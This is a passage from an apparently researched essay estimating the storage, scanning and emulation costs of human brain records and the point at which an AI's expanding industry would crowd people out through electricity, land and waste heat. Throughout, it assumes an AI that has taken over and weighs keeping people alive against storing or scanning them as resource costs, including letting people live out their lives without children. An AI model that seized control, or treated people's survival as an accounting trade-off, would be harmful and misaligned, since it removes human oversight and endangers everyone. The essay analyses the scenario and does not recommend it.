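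People sometimes confuse the size of brain images with the amount of information in a brain, because figures of about a petabyte are quoted for both. In 2024 Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues published images of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of a brain, which surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy. The images took up 1.4 petabytes. Software detected about 150 million synapses in the sample. At 41.3 bits per synapse, the wiring of the whole sample would fit in less than a gigabyte.

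In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and another team finished mapping the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with about 166,000 neurons. Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2 to 3 per cent of the whole. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as of September 2025 the 2024 sample was still the largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to trace its wiring, and people had checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons by hand.

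An AI could save a great deal of space by extracting the connectome and deleting the images, but scanning destroys the brain, so anything the AI failed to extract would be lost. For this reason, Zanichelli and colleagues expect that early projects will have to keep enough image data to show the insides of cells. They report that the best compression methods shrink images by a factor of 128 without harming the reconstruction, which would bring one brain down to about 19 exabytes. They estimate that storing a human connectome would take between 1 petabyte and 100 exabytes, depending on compression.

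| What the record holds | One person | 8.3 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Learned memory (Landauer's estimate) | 125 megabytes | 1 exabyte |
| Connectome with synapse strengths | 1 petabyte | 8,300 zettabytes |
| Connectome with 20 proteins per synapse | 3 petabytes | 25,000 zettabytes |
| Images compressed 128 times | 19 exabytes | 160 million zettabytes |
| Raw images | 2.4 zettabytes | 20 billion zettabytes |

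### One petabyte on disks, tape, glass and DNA

A large hard disk holds about 30 terabytes, weighs about 0.7 kg and draws about 7 W while it spins. A petabyte fills 34 of these disks, which together weigh 24 kg. They draw about 240 W while spinning and no power when switched off. The 240 W is more than twice the power a living body uses, but only a fifteenth of the 3.5 kW that a person would use in a habitat with microbial food and present levels of energy use.

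Tape needs no power between readings. A cartridge in the LTO-10 format, released in 2025, holds 30 terabytes and weighs about 0.2 kg, so a petabyte on tape weighs about 7 kg.

Glass lasts much longer. *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage*, which Microsoft's Project Silica team published in *Nature* in February 2026, describes using very short laser pulses to make tiny marks in 301 layers inside a glass plate. A plate 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick holds 4.8 terabytes and weighs about 63 grams, so a petabyte takes 209 plates weighing 13 kg in total. Borosilicate glass is cheaper and easier to write and read, but it holds only 2 terabytes per plate, according to Microsoft's slides *Project Silica* (2026), so a petabyte would weigh about 32 kg. Microsoft finished the research in 2025 and isn't yet selling the system. The slides describe the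 laser as the only remaining obstacle.

Writing data on glass takes 10.1 billionths of a joule per bit, or 81 million joules for a petabyte. A living body uses that much energy in a little over nine days. The figure may leave out some of the electricity that runs the laser and the machinery, but even a hundred times as much energy would run a body for only two and a half years. Speed is a bigger difficulty, because one laser beam writes 25.6 million bits a second and would need ten years to write one person's petabyte.

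DNA is by far the most compact medium. One machine builds strands whose sequence of four chemical units encodes the data, and another reads them back. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski recovered files without error from DNA at a density of 215 petabytes per gram, even though the sample held more than a thousand copies of each strand. A petabyte at that density weighs less than 5 milligrams, about as much as a few grains of sugar. But they spent $7,000 making the DNA for about two megabytes. At that price, writing one person's connectome would have cost more than $3 trillion.

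An AI that didn't need the data soon could store the brain itself, using chemicals to fix its structure in place, and scan it later or never. A brain weighs about 1.4 kg, a tenth as much as the glass plates that would hold its connectome. It would also keep some of the chemistry that a connectome omits, although nobody knows how well the fixed tissue would last for thousands of years.

If a record had to be sufficiently detailed, keeping the brain itself would be the only sensible choice. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a file of how a person's atoms were arranged. A brain contains about 1.4 × 10²⁶ atoms, so even at 10 bits per atom, a file for the brain alone would take about 1.8 × 10²⁶ bytes. Storing it would take some 800 tonnes of DNA.

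### Records of 8.3 billion people

At one petabyte each, connectomes for everyone alive would take up 8,300 zettabytes (8.3 × 10²⁴ bytes). *Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026*, a report by the market research company IDC, estimates that the world had 7.9 zettabytes of installed storage in 2021. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a forecast of about 16 zettabytes for 2025, roughly 1/500 of what the connectomes would need.

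| Medium | Weight per petabyte | Weight for everyone | Power to keep one petabyte | Likely lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 24 kg | 200 million tonnes | 240 W spinning, none when off | years to decades |
| Tape | 7 kg | 60 million tonnes | none | decades |
| Glass | 13 kg | 110 million tonnes | none | over 10,000 years |
| DNA | 5 milligrams | 39 tonnes | none | thousands of years if cool and sealed |

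Storing 8.3 billion petabytes in DNA, at 215 petabytes per gram, would take 3.9 × 10⁷ grams, or 39 tonnes, which one large lorry could carry. Storing the same data on disks would take 280 billion drives, and keeping them all spinning would need 2 × 10¹² W, an eighth of humanity's average power use in 2013.

These totals matter most just after a takeover, before an AI has had time to build more storage. All the world's storage in 2025 would have held about 16 million connectomes, or the raw images of six brains, so on the first day an AI could neither store everyone's connectome nor move everyone into habitats. If storage doubled every four years, as the figures for 2021 and 2025 suggest, it would take nine more doublings, or 36 years, to reach the 8,300 zettabytes needed for everyone's connectome. An AI that doubled its factories' output every year would get there much sooner.

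IDC puts the cost of the 7.9 zettabytes of storage installed in 2021 at $370 billion, or about $47,000 per petabyte. IDC's *Enterprise Storage Systems Market Insights* (2026) gives a much higher price for large companies' storage systems, which rose from about $0.29 per gigabyte in the first quarter of 2026 to $0.39 in the second, mainly because memory chips and other components became more expensive. At $0.39 per gigabyte, a petabyte costs $390,000. At these two prices, storing everyone's connectome would cost between $390 trillion and $3,200 trillion, or from about three to nearly thirty times annual world economic output. An AI that owned the factories wouldn't pay these prices, but they indicate how much present-day industry the storage would require.

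Writing everyone's connectome on glass would take a tiny share of the resources of an AI with a large industry in space. It would use 6.7 × 10¹⁷ joules, the energy in the sunlight that Earth intercepts in four seconds, and the plates would weigh about a fifth as much as the people.

This holds for connectomes but not for raw images. The raw images of one brain would fill about 32,000 tonnes of glass. An AI that kept every image on glass would use about thirty times as much matter as one that housed people in copies of the Stanford torus, which takes 1,000 tonnes per resident. Compressing the images by a factor of 128 would reduce the glass to 250 tonnes per person, and storing them uncompressed in DNA would take about 11 kg.

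### Keeping records for thousands of years

Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026) notes that tapes and hard disks degrade within a few years or decades. *Direct-Readout Optical Archival Storage in Fused Silica Using QR Microstructures* adds that the copying this requires risks damaging or losing data.

Copying the record takes little energy, but making new disks takes much more. Suppose that making a hard disk uses 300 million joules and that an AI replaces every disk after ten years. Replacing the 34 disks that hold one person's record would then take an average of about 30 W, a third of what a living body uses, even if the disks were switched off nearly all the time.

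The estimate that marks in glass would last more than 10,000 years comes from accelerated ageing. Researchers heat the glass, measure how fast the marks fade, and calculate how slowly they would fade at ordinary temperatures. This is a standard method, but the calculation is reliable only if the same process causes the fading at both temperatures. Heating also doesn't test for damage from radiation or impacts.

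How long DNA lasts depends heavily on its surroundings. In 2012 Morten Allentoft and colleagues studied the bones of moa, extinct birds from New Zealand, and estimated that a stretch of 242 units had an even chance of breaking within 521 years at about 13 °C. At that rate, fewer than two in a million such stretches would be whole after 10,000 years, and a store with a thousand copies of each strand would almost certainly be unreadable. DNA lasts much longer when it is kept dry and sealed. In 2015 Robert Grass and colleagues enclosed DNA in tiny glass beads and recovered the data without error after a week at 70 °C, which they equated to 2,000 years in central Europe. It should last far longer in a freezer.

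Radiation also limits how long DNA lasts, but it acts more slowly. At ground level, natural radiation would break roughly 2 per cent of strands 200 units long in a million years. In deep space, where radiation is nearly 200 times worse, most unshielded strands would break in that time. Shielding them is easy because the store is compact. Everyone's records on DNA would fit in a ball less than 4 metres across, and covering it with 5 metres of rock would take about 4,000 tonnes. That is half a gram of shielding per person, compared with nearly 1,000 tonnes per person in the torus.

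Accidents still happen, so a careful AI would keep spare data, most simply by making extra copies. Suppose each glass plate has a 1 per cent chance of being ruined in a century and an AI keeps three copies of ten plates. The chance of losing all three copies of a particular plate is one in a million, so the chance of losing the data on any of the ten is about one in 100,000.

An error-correcting code is about fifty times safer than the copies and uses fourteen plates instead of thirty. An AI could calculate four extra plates from the ten originals so that any ten of the fourteen are enough to restore all the data. The data is lost only if at least five plates fail in the same century, and the chance of that is about one in 5 million.

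Both calculations assume that plates fail independently, but a fire or an asteroid could destroy a whole store at once. An AI would therefore need stores in several places, which would require some of the extra storage that full copies need. Zanichelli and colleagues allow for two to three times the basic storage as backup, which would bring the weight of DNA needed for everyone's records to about 80 to 120 tonnes.

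An inert record needs no power in storage, but over very long periods someone has to inspect it, replace failed plates and occasionally copy it. If 1 per cent of plates failed every century and nobody replaced them, only 37 per cent would survive for 10,000 years, too few for the code to work.

This upkeep would still take little energy. If an AI rewrote every glass plate once every 10,000 years, the writing would use an average of about a quarter of a milliwatt per person. For 8.3 billion people, that is about 2 megawatts, the output of one wind turbine in a good wind. Their living bodies would use 830,000 megawatts in food alone.

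## The costs of making a record and of running one

Storing a finished record takes almost no energy, but an AI first has to read the record out of a brain. The recorded person then experiences nothing more until a computer runs the record. With present technology, scanning a brain takes more energy than keeping a person alive in a habitat for a lifetime, and so does running the record for one month.

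### Two ways of reading a brain

Light waves are too long to show the finest nerve fibres, so technicians use an electron microscope. They fix the brain with chemicals, stain its membranes with heavy metals such as osmium, and cut it into sections about 30 nanometres thick. The microscope photographs each section, and software lines up the pictures and traces every neuron from one to the next. A fibre one millimetre long crosses some 33,000 sections, and a few damaged ones can interrupt the tracing.

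Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. Technicians soak a small block in chemicals that form a gel throughout it, then add water. The gel swells 16 to 24 times in every direction, carrying the tissue's proteins with it, and an ordinary light microscope can then pick out single synapses. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) points out that a human brain expanded to 24 times its normal length could be over 3.5 metres long, so the work has to be done in pieces.

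The most useful cost estimates for both methods come from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. Its author made the calculations with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and calls them rough, but most are simple enough to check. Their unit is the microscope-year, which is one microscope running continuously for a year.

For electron microscopy, the essay starts from a projection by Zanichelli and colleagues that 20 of the fastest machines would need about four years, or 80 microscope-years, to image a mouse brain. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so imaging it would take about 190,000 microscope-years, which the essay estimates would cost around $100 billion. Collins and colleagues used the speeds of particular microscopes to estimate between 333,000 and 3.6 million microscope-years.

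The $100 billion figure is near the bottom of the range that current prices imply. If each machine lasted four years, imaging one brain would use up about 47,500 machines. The total would be $100 billion only if each machine cost about $1 million to buy and another $1 million to maintain. The 61-beam model that imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex cost about $4 million. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that an hour on an advanced machine costs $1,000 to $5,000, and at those rates one brain would cost at least $1.7 trillion.

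Expansion microscopy is slower so far. The best demonstration imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. But the demonstration used a standard laboratory microscope. Another design records 56 times as many image points per second, though not yet in enough detail. Combining that speed with the demonstration's detail would reduce the total to about 16,000 microscope-years. At $250,000 each, 16,000 such microscopes would cost $4 billion and could image one brain in a year.

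Nobody has built this combination, and $4 billion covers little besides the microscopes. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, describes a way to map a mouse brain for $100 million, also using expansion microscopy. Scaling that up 2,400 times gives $240 billion for a human brain. Costs should fall with practice, but $4 billion is best read as what a mature industry might achieve.

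### What automation could reduce

Human labour is the easiest cost to remove. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's mistakes. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working for a year. A capable AI could do nearly all of this correction. The initial tracing needs surprisingly little computing, about 33 years on one Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, if the software uses the more efficient of two current methods. The non-profit research organisation E11 Bio (2024) expects to cut the cost of mapping a brain at least a hundredfold, mainly by giving each neuron its own combination of protein labels so that software can check its own tracing. But the neurons have to make those labels while the brain is alive, and the viruses that deliver the genes for them reach only 5 to 20 per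 cent of brain cells at best.

Robots could also handle the tissue. The essay divides a brain into 1.2 million one-cubic-millimetre blocks. Each block needs four to five days of soaking, swelling and staining, and about two hours of handling. More robots and microscopes would shorten the wait but leave the number of microscope-years unchanged, and the chemistry would still take several weeks. Scanning destroys the brain, so even an automated process couldn't undo a mistake, and a careful AI would practise on mice first.

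According to the essay, even a superintelligence probably couldn't find a fundamentally better method. X-rays can image tissue without slicing it, but so far only in specks a few hundredths of a millimetre across, and so slowly that a human brain would take millions of years. The limits of existing methods are only weak evidence about the limits of engineering.

Scanning could become a million times more efficient before the energy of the light itself became the limit, although nobody knows how to build such a scanner. If the optimised microscope draws 500 W, it uses about half a millionth of a joule for each image point. A photon of green light carries 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so even a million photons per point would carry less than a millionth of the energy the microscope uses.

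### When a scan pays for itself

Making the record would take 16,000 microscope-years at 500 W, which comes to 8 million watt-years, or 2.5 × 10¹⁴ joules. A body that runs on 100 W would use that much energy in 80,000 years. After this break-even time, feeding a person would have used more energy than making the record.

A person needs more than the energy in food, and the more energy they need, the shorter the break-even time. The table lists this time for different ways of living, calculated by dividing the energy of one scan by the power each requires.

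| Power to keep one person | Optimised scan | 1,000 times cheaper | A million times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food energy alone, 100 W | 80,000 years | 80 years | 1 month |
| Making microbial food, 1.2 kW | 6,700 years | 7 years | 2 days |
| Microbial food and present energy use, 3.5 kW | 2,300 years | 2 years | 20 hours |
| Crops under lamps and present energy use, 19 kW | 410 years | 5 months | 4 hours |

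The 500 W is assumed, and the break-even times rise or fall in proportion to it. Electron microscopy at the same power would multiply the first column by 12, and electron microscopes usually draw more power. The table also leaves out the energy needed to make the equipment, which is probably much larger. The world economy uses roughly 5 million joules per dollar of output. At that rate, if $4 billion worth of microscopes lasted long enough to scan four brains, each brain's share would be 5 × 10¹⁵ joules, twenty times the electricity for its scan. In a habitat with microbial food, the break-even time would then be nearly 50,000 years instead of 2,300.

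Whether scanning people takes less energy than keeping them alive therefore depends heavily on how long an AI would otherwise have kept them. Keeping one person in that habitat for eighty years takes 280,000 watt-years, about 1/29 of the electricity for the optimised scan. Letting today's people live out their lives without having children would therefore take less energy than scanning them. But if the AI expected to house each person's descendants for a million years, scanning would take less energy, even with the equipment included.

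Storing the fixed brain unscanned would avoid nearly all of this cost, since it takes only some chemicals and a few weeks at most.

### Running an emulation

A record is like a circuit diagram, and running it requires rules for how the parts behave. According to the essay, these rules would probably be mostly the same for everyone, so an AI would have to work them out only once. By its estimate, a hundred million measurements on laboratory-grown neurons would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, about a dollar for each person alive, but no one knows how many measurements are needed. Small errors in the rules could matter, because drugs that slightly change how synapses adapt can alter memory and mood.

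The computing is a cost for each person. In the model that the essay uses, each of a brain's 170 trillion synapses takes about 8 arithmetic operations per step, and there are 10,000 steps in a second:

1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 8 operations × 10,000 steps = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

Most of this arithmetic is unnecessary, since a typical neuron fires only about once a second and its synapses do little in between. A program could update a synapse only when a signal reaches it. The essay estimates that this would reduce the computation for the whole emulation by a factor of 10 to 50. The reduction is not larger because neurons still need updating at every step and present chips are bad at scattered updates.

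Memory then becomes the bottleneck. The chips must hold the current state of every synapse, including the information it needs to learn, and this takes 1 to 3.5 petabytes of fast memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes. The essay concludes that an emulation running at the speed of a living brain would need 10,000 to 40,000 of these chips, which would rent for $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The low end depends on the program being able to ignore many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has tested.

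An H100 draws up to 700 W, so the chips would need 7 to 28 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment could double that. The chips alone would use 70,000 to 280,000 times as much power as a human body, and 350,000 to 1.4 million times as much as the 20 W brain being emulated. They would use at least 35 times the 200 kW per man that BIOS-3, the Siberian habitat, needed.

The H100 suits this job poorly because most of the chips would be needed for their memory, while their processors sat nearly idle. Nvidia's later B300 has 288 gigabytes and needs a little over half as much power per gigabyte. Specialized hardware does somewhat better. Intel's Hala Point, a 2024 machine built to imitate networks of neurons, has 128 billion synapses and draws up to 2.6 kilowatts. Matching the number of synapses in a brain would take about 1,300 of these machines, drawing up to 3.5 megawatts in total. Their neurons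 are also much simpler than those in the essay's model.

These estimates also assume that the model has the right amount of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues quote a 2008 range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on whether an emulation can simplify whole groups of neurons or must track how clusters of molecules are distributed inside each cell. They expect that settling the question will require experiments on small animals.

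### What physics allows

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that ordinary silicon chips could reach at most 4.7 × 10¹⁵ simple four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. If the essay's emulation became 200 times more efficient with no other change, it would need 35 to 140 kW, still more than is needed to support a person who eats crops grown under lamps.

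A redesigned machine could use less power by not using thousands of processors as memory. If it updates only when signals arrive, the essay's model needs about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Chips at the silicon ceiling would use about 130 W to perform that many four-bit operations. Most of the calculations need greater precision, which might raise this to 2 kW, and moving data would add more. An emulation on the best possible silicon might therefore need close to the power that a habitat needs. If the emulation had to track those clusters of molecules, at 10³⁰ operations per second, the same chips would use 2 × 10¹⁴ W for one person, which is a thousandth of the sunlight Earth intercepts.

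Thermodynamics sets a much lower limit. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, known as the Landauer limit. According to *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), a switch in a modern computer uses about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or 3,500 times as much. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) applies the Landauer limit to a simulated brain that performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and erases 128 bits in each, which gives a minimum of 2.37 W.

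That figure depends on how many bits the simulation has to erase. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) suggests that a brain may lose only about one bit each time a neuron fires, or 10¹¹ bits a second. Erasing them at Landauer's minimum would take less than a billionth of a watt. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound, and no known design comes near it. Living brains are better evidence of how little power is enough, since they run on 20 W.

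Landauer's minimum falls with temperature, so a computer in the cold outer solar system could in principle use less energy than one on Earth. Refrigerating a warm computer wouldn't help, because the refrigerator would use all the energy saved. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could go below the minimum, but they save energy mainly by working slowly, and correcting their errors uses some of the energy they save.

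### Running people slowly or rarely

An AI could reduce the energy an emulation uses by running it only part of the time. On H100s, an emulation that ran for between one and four and a half hours a year would use as much energy as a person living all year in a habitat with microbial food. Over eighty years, it would have between four and fifteen days of experience.

Slowing the emulation down similarly leaves the energy for each year of experience about the same, unless the slower pace allows more efficient hardware. At a hundredth of normal speed, the emulation might need a hundredth of the processing power, but it would take a century to live through one year. A slow emulation might be able to keep its data in cheaper memory that draws less power. On an ideal reversible computer, halving the speed roughly halves the energy of each operation, so the emulation would use half as much energy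 for each year it experienced and a quarter of the power.

### Which option is cheaper, and when

Earth intercepts about 21 megawatts of sunlight for each person alive. Solar panels that turned 20 per cent of that sunlight into electricity would supply 4.2 megawatts per person, less than one emulation needs on H100s.

| What the emulation replaces | Electricity per person | Efficiency gain needed over H100s |
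|---|---|---|
| A share of Earth's sunlight | 4.2 MW | 2 to 7 times |
| A habitat with crops under lamps | 19 kW | 360 to 1,500 times |
| A habitat with microbial food | 3.5 kW | 2,000 to 8,000 times |
| The energy in food alone | 100 W | 70,000 to 280,000 times |

The usual ranking, in which emulations use fewer resources than habitats, therefore holds only after computers have improved by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Silicon could provide up to a 200-fold improvement. Sandberg suggests that simpler models of neurons might save another factor of a hundred and specialised hardware a factor of ten to a hundred, although some of these savings overlap. Together they could be enough to make an emulation use fewer resources than a habitat, provided it doesn't need molecular detail.

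The conditions for a record to take fewer resources than a habitat are much easier to meet if nobody runs the record. An unscanned brain meets them almost at once, and a scanned one meets them after the break-even time, which could be anything from hours to tens of thousands of years. Just after a takeover, an AI would have roughly the chips and microscopes that people had built. Preserving brains would then take the fewest resources of any way to keep a trace of a person, and running emulations would take the most.

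## When industry on Earth would crowd people out

An AI would lose almost nothing by leaving people on an intact Earth while its industry was small. The conflict would begin when its factories, power stations and computers needed people's land or overheated the planet. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano argued that rapid industrial growth would ruin the climate, and that this mattered much more than a Dyson swarm blocking the Sun. Calculations support his view that the climate would be ruined before the Sun was blocked, but people would probably run short of land and electricity before either happened.

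### What industry uses now

World energy supply passed 600 × 10¹⁸ joules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That is an average of about 19 terawatts (TW), or 19 × 10¹² W. Supply grew by 1.7 per cent that year, and at that rate it would double in about 41 years.

Data centres still use very little of the world's energy. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts their electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 billion watts, or 0.3 per cent of the world's energy supply. Their use grew by 17 per cent that year, and by 50 per cent at sites that specialise in AI. The agency expects it to reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity.

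Estimates of data centres' land and water use depend on what researchers count. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026) calculates the land and water needed to generate data centres' electricity. Zawya's *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030* gives their land figures as 6,900 square kilometres in 2025 and over 14,500 in 2030, the latter about a ten-thousandth of Earth's land. One of the researchers told CJWW, a Canadian radio station, that generating the electricity used 4.5 trillion litres of water in 2025 and would use 9.3 trillion in 2030, not counting cooling. Arup's *Data centre futures water* quotes a much lower estimate from the International Energy Agency, 0.56 trillion litres a year rising to 1.2 trillion in 2030. Even 9.3 trillion litres is about 0.2 per cent of the fresh water people withdraw each year.

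Shortages appear locally long before they show up in world totals. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), a United Nations press release, reports that data centres took 21 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, more than all the country's urban homes. The grid operator has paused new approvals around Dublin until 2028. In Uruguay, a company planned a water-intensive data centre in the same year that a drought emptied Montevideo's reservoirs.

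### How much heat Earth can shed

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it to space. Averaged over the globe, day and night, 340 W of sunlight reaches each square metre. Earth reflects 30 per cent of this and absorbs the rest, 238 W. To stay at a steady temperature, it must radiate the same amount back to space.

A warmer body radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins (K), which count degrees Celsius from absolute zero. A planet that radiates 238 W per square metre has a radiating temperature of 255 K, or −18 °C. Earth's surface averages about 288 K because greenhouse gases trap heat below the level from which most of it escapes. If industry adds Q watts of heat per square metre, the temperature settles at

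new temperature = old temperature × (1 + Q/238)^¼.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, also apply this formula to the surface. They put today's waste heat at 0.04 W per square metre, compared with 2.7 W from the greenhouse gases people have added. Waste heat is therefore a trivial cause of present warming.

The heat from industry would become significant if industry kept doubling. Earth intercepts 1.74 × 10¹⁷ W of sunlight. Starting from 20 TW, industry would release 1 per cent of that after about six and a half doublings, when it would be 87 times as large. This would add 3.4 W per square metre and raise Earth's radiating temperature by 0.9 °C. If the surface temperature rose by the same proportion, the surface would warm by 1.0 °C. After nearly ten doublings, industry would release 10 per cent as much heat as Earth receives in sunlight, and the surface would warm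 by almost 10 °C.

The table extends the calculation to higher temperatures and converts doublings to years.

| Eventual surface warming | Waste heat as a share of Earth's sunlight | Doublings from 20 TW | If industry doubles monthly | Yearly | Every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 1% | 6.4 | 6 months | 6 years | 130 years |
| 6 °C | 6% | 9.0 | 9 months | 9 years | 180 years |
| 10 °C | 10% | 9.8 | 10 months | 10 years | 200 years |
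| 12 °C | 12% | 10.1 | 10 months | 10 years | 200 years |
| 42 °C | 50% | 12.1 | 12 months | 12 years | 240 years |
| 85 °C | 127% | 13.4 | 13 months | 13 years | 270 years |

Balbi and Lingam take several of these temperatures from earlier research. Rapid warming of about 6 °C might make ecosystems collapse worldwide, because species depend on one another. At 12 °C, heat stress could make large areas uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. At about 42 °C, so much water vapour would rise into the upper atmosphere that Earth could lose its oceans to space. The last row is the boiling point of water. Four doublings would turn a bad climate into one that would kill nearly everyone outdoors.

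The formula probably understates the warming, because it ignores changes in the atmosphere as the planet heats up. When Balbi and Lingam tested it against a climate model of the United States and western Europe in 2100, the formula gave 0.36 °C of warming and the model gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The effect of carbon dioxide suggests that the formula needs a larger correction. Doubling the concentration of carbon dioxide traps about 3.9 W per square metre, and climate scientists expect about 3 °C of warming from that, whereas the formula gives only 1.2 °C. The review *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) stresses that the effect of heat depends on how sensitive the local climate is as well as on the amount of heat.

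However, the warming would take time. The top 75 metres of the ocean would take about two years to warm by one degree if waste heat equalled 1 per cent of sunlight, and two to three months if it equalled 10 per cent. An industry that doubled every month could therefore pass every row of the table before the sea surface had warmed by 10 °C. Land would warm faster, especially near the factories. But if the AI then moved the industry elsewhere, Earth might escape the worst of the warming.

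Solar power adds less heat than nuclear power because it uses sunlight that already reaches Earth. Dark panels still warm the planet by absorbing light that Earth would otherwise have reflected. A perfectly black panel that turned 20 per cent of the light into electricity would add up to 1.5 joules of heat for every joule of electricity. A nuclear plant that turned a third of its heat into electricity would add 3 joules. If black panels covered the whole planet, the formula gives a warming of 27 °C.

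*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calculates that Earth would reach the boiling point in 67 years if energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, although the heavy hydrogen in the oceans could fuel fusion reactors for about 147. The date is this early because the paper applies the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand to the whole world's energy use. If only data centres grew that fast, starting from their present 55 billion watts, Earth would reach the same limit in about a century. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, and the paper calls building solar collectors in space "the obvious next step".

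### How fast industry could double

New factories need workers, which currently limits how fast industry can grow. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates how quickly the whole industrial system, including robots, could make copies of itself if AI and robots could do all the work. He based the calculation on United States government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others.

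He found that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years including construction time. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years. Growth would start more slowly, because the economy has few robots and few machines that make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again.

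Binder's estimate is cautious in assuming no new technology, but bold in assuming that robots can do everything workers did in 2017. Present growth is slower. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production doubles about every three years. A shortage of precision gears for robot joints would currently limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, which is 30 times present output.

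Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, expects growth to speed up. Its 2025 article *The industrial explosion* suggests that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take between two and seven and a half years, instead of the ten years needed at a constant growth rate. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week, which they connect with later technologies such as building things atom by atom.

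One reader of the Forethought article replied that the energy needed to make solar panels would prevent a solar-powered factory from copying itself so quickly. Today's panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. If all their output went into making more panels, the number of panels would double in about eight months at best. Monthly doubling would need panels that generated that much energy in six weeks. Better panels might do that, and nuclear power might avoid the problem, but weekly doubling would need technology that nobody has built.

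Binder's figures are the best documented of these. In his schedule, electricity doubles every year after the first two doublings. Waste heat would then reach 1 per cent of Earth's sunlight about ten years after full automation began, and 10 per cent after about fourteen. Without fossil fuels, it would take roughly 15 and 22 years. Energy use would have to double more than 37 times from today's level before a Dyson swarm captured even 1 per cent of the Sun's output. Christiano is therefore right that heat would come first, if the AI built up its industry on Earth before moving into space.

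### Electricity and land

Long before waste heat mattered, the AI's industry would compete with people for electricity. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and builders at the start of the boom, so the prices of physical goods would rise. If demand for power from factories and data centres grew faster than anyone could build power stations, household bills would probably rise as well. The AI could prevent this by reserving people's present supply for them. After a takeover, the reserved share would be large at first, but it would be at most an eighth of the total once total supply had doubled three times.

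Land would come next if the industry ran on sunlight. At the median solar farm's efficiency and average global sunlight, a square metre of land yields about 8 W of electricity, so generating 20 TW would take 2.6 million square kilometres. After about two and a half more doublings, the solar farms would cover an area equal to all the world's cropland, about 16 million square kilometres, and after six, an area equal to all the land on Earth. More efficient and tightly packed panels would allow two more doublings before either point.

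The AI could delay this conflict by building where few people live or farm. Solar farms across the Sahara could generate about 110 TW, enough for the first two and a half doublings, although the power would have to travel a long way. Using nuclear reactors and building at sea would delay the conflict further. In "AI 2027", the AI builds at sea before it takes the places where people live.

Alternatively, the AI could take the fields and feed everyone on microbes. This would take 10 TW of electricity, which is half of today's energy supply but only 0.6 per cent of what industry would use once it consumed 1 per cent of Earth's sunlight. If the AI doubled its industry every year, feeding people this way would therefore use a large share of its energy for the first few years, but a small share soon afterwards.

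### Climate, air and oceans

Carbon dioxide could damage the climate before waste heat did. Fossil fuels supplied 86 per cent of the world's primary energy in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source of new energy in 2025*. Burning them releases about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that each trillion tonnes emitted warms the planet by about 0.45 °C.

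If industry kept the same mix of fuels and doubled every year until its energy use equalled 1 per cent of Earth's sunlight, it would release about 4.7 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, enough for 2.1 °C of further warming. Waste heat at that level would add 1 °C before the atmosphere responded and perhaps 2 to 3 °C afterwards. The two effects would be similar in size, but the carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries after the factories closed.

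An industry that doubled every month would reach the same size in a twelfth of the time and release a twelfth as much carbon dioxide, enough to warm the Earth by about 0.2 °C. Its waste heat would be unchanged, because that depends on the industry's size and not on how quickly it grew. Christiano worries most about rapid development, but carbon dioxide would do more damage if industry grew slowly.

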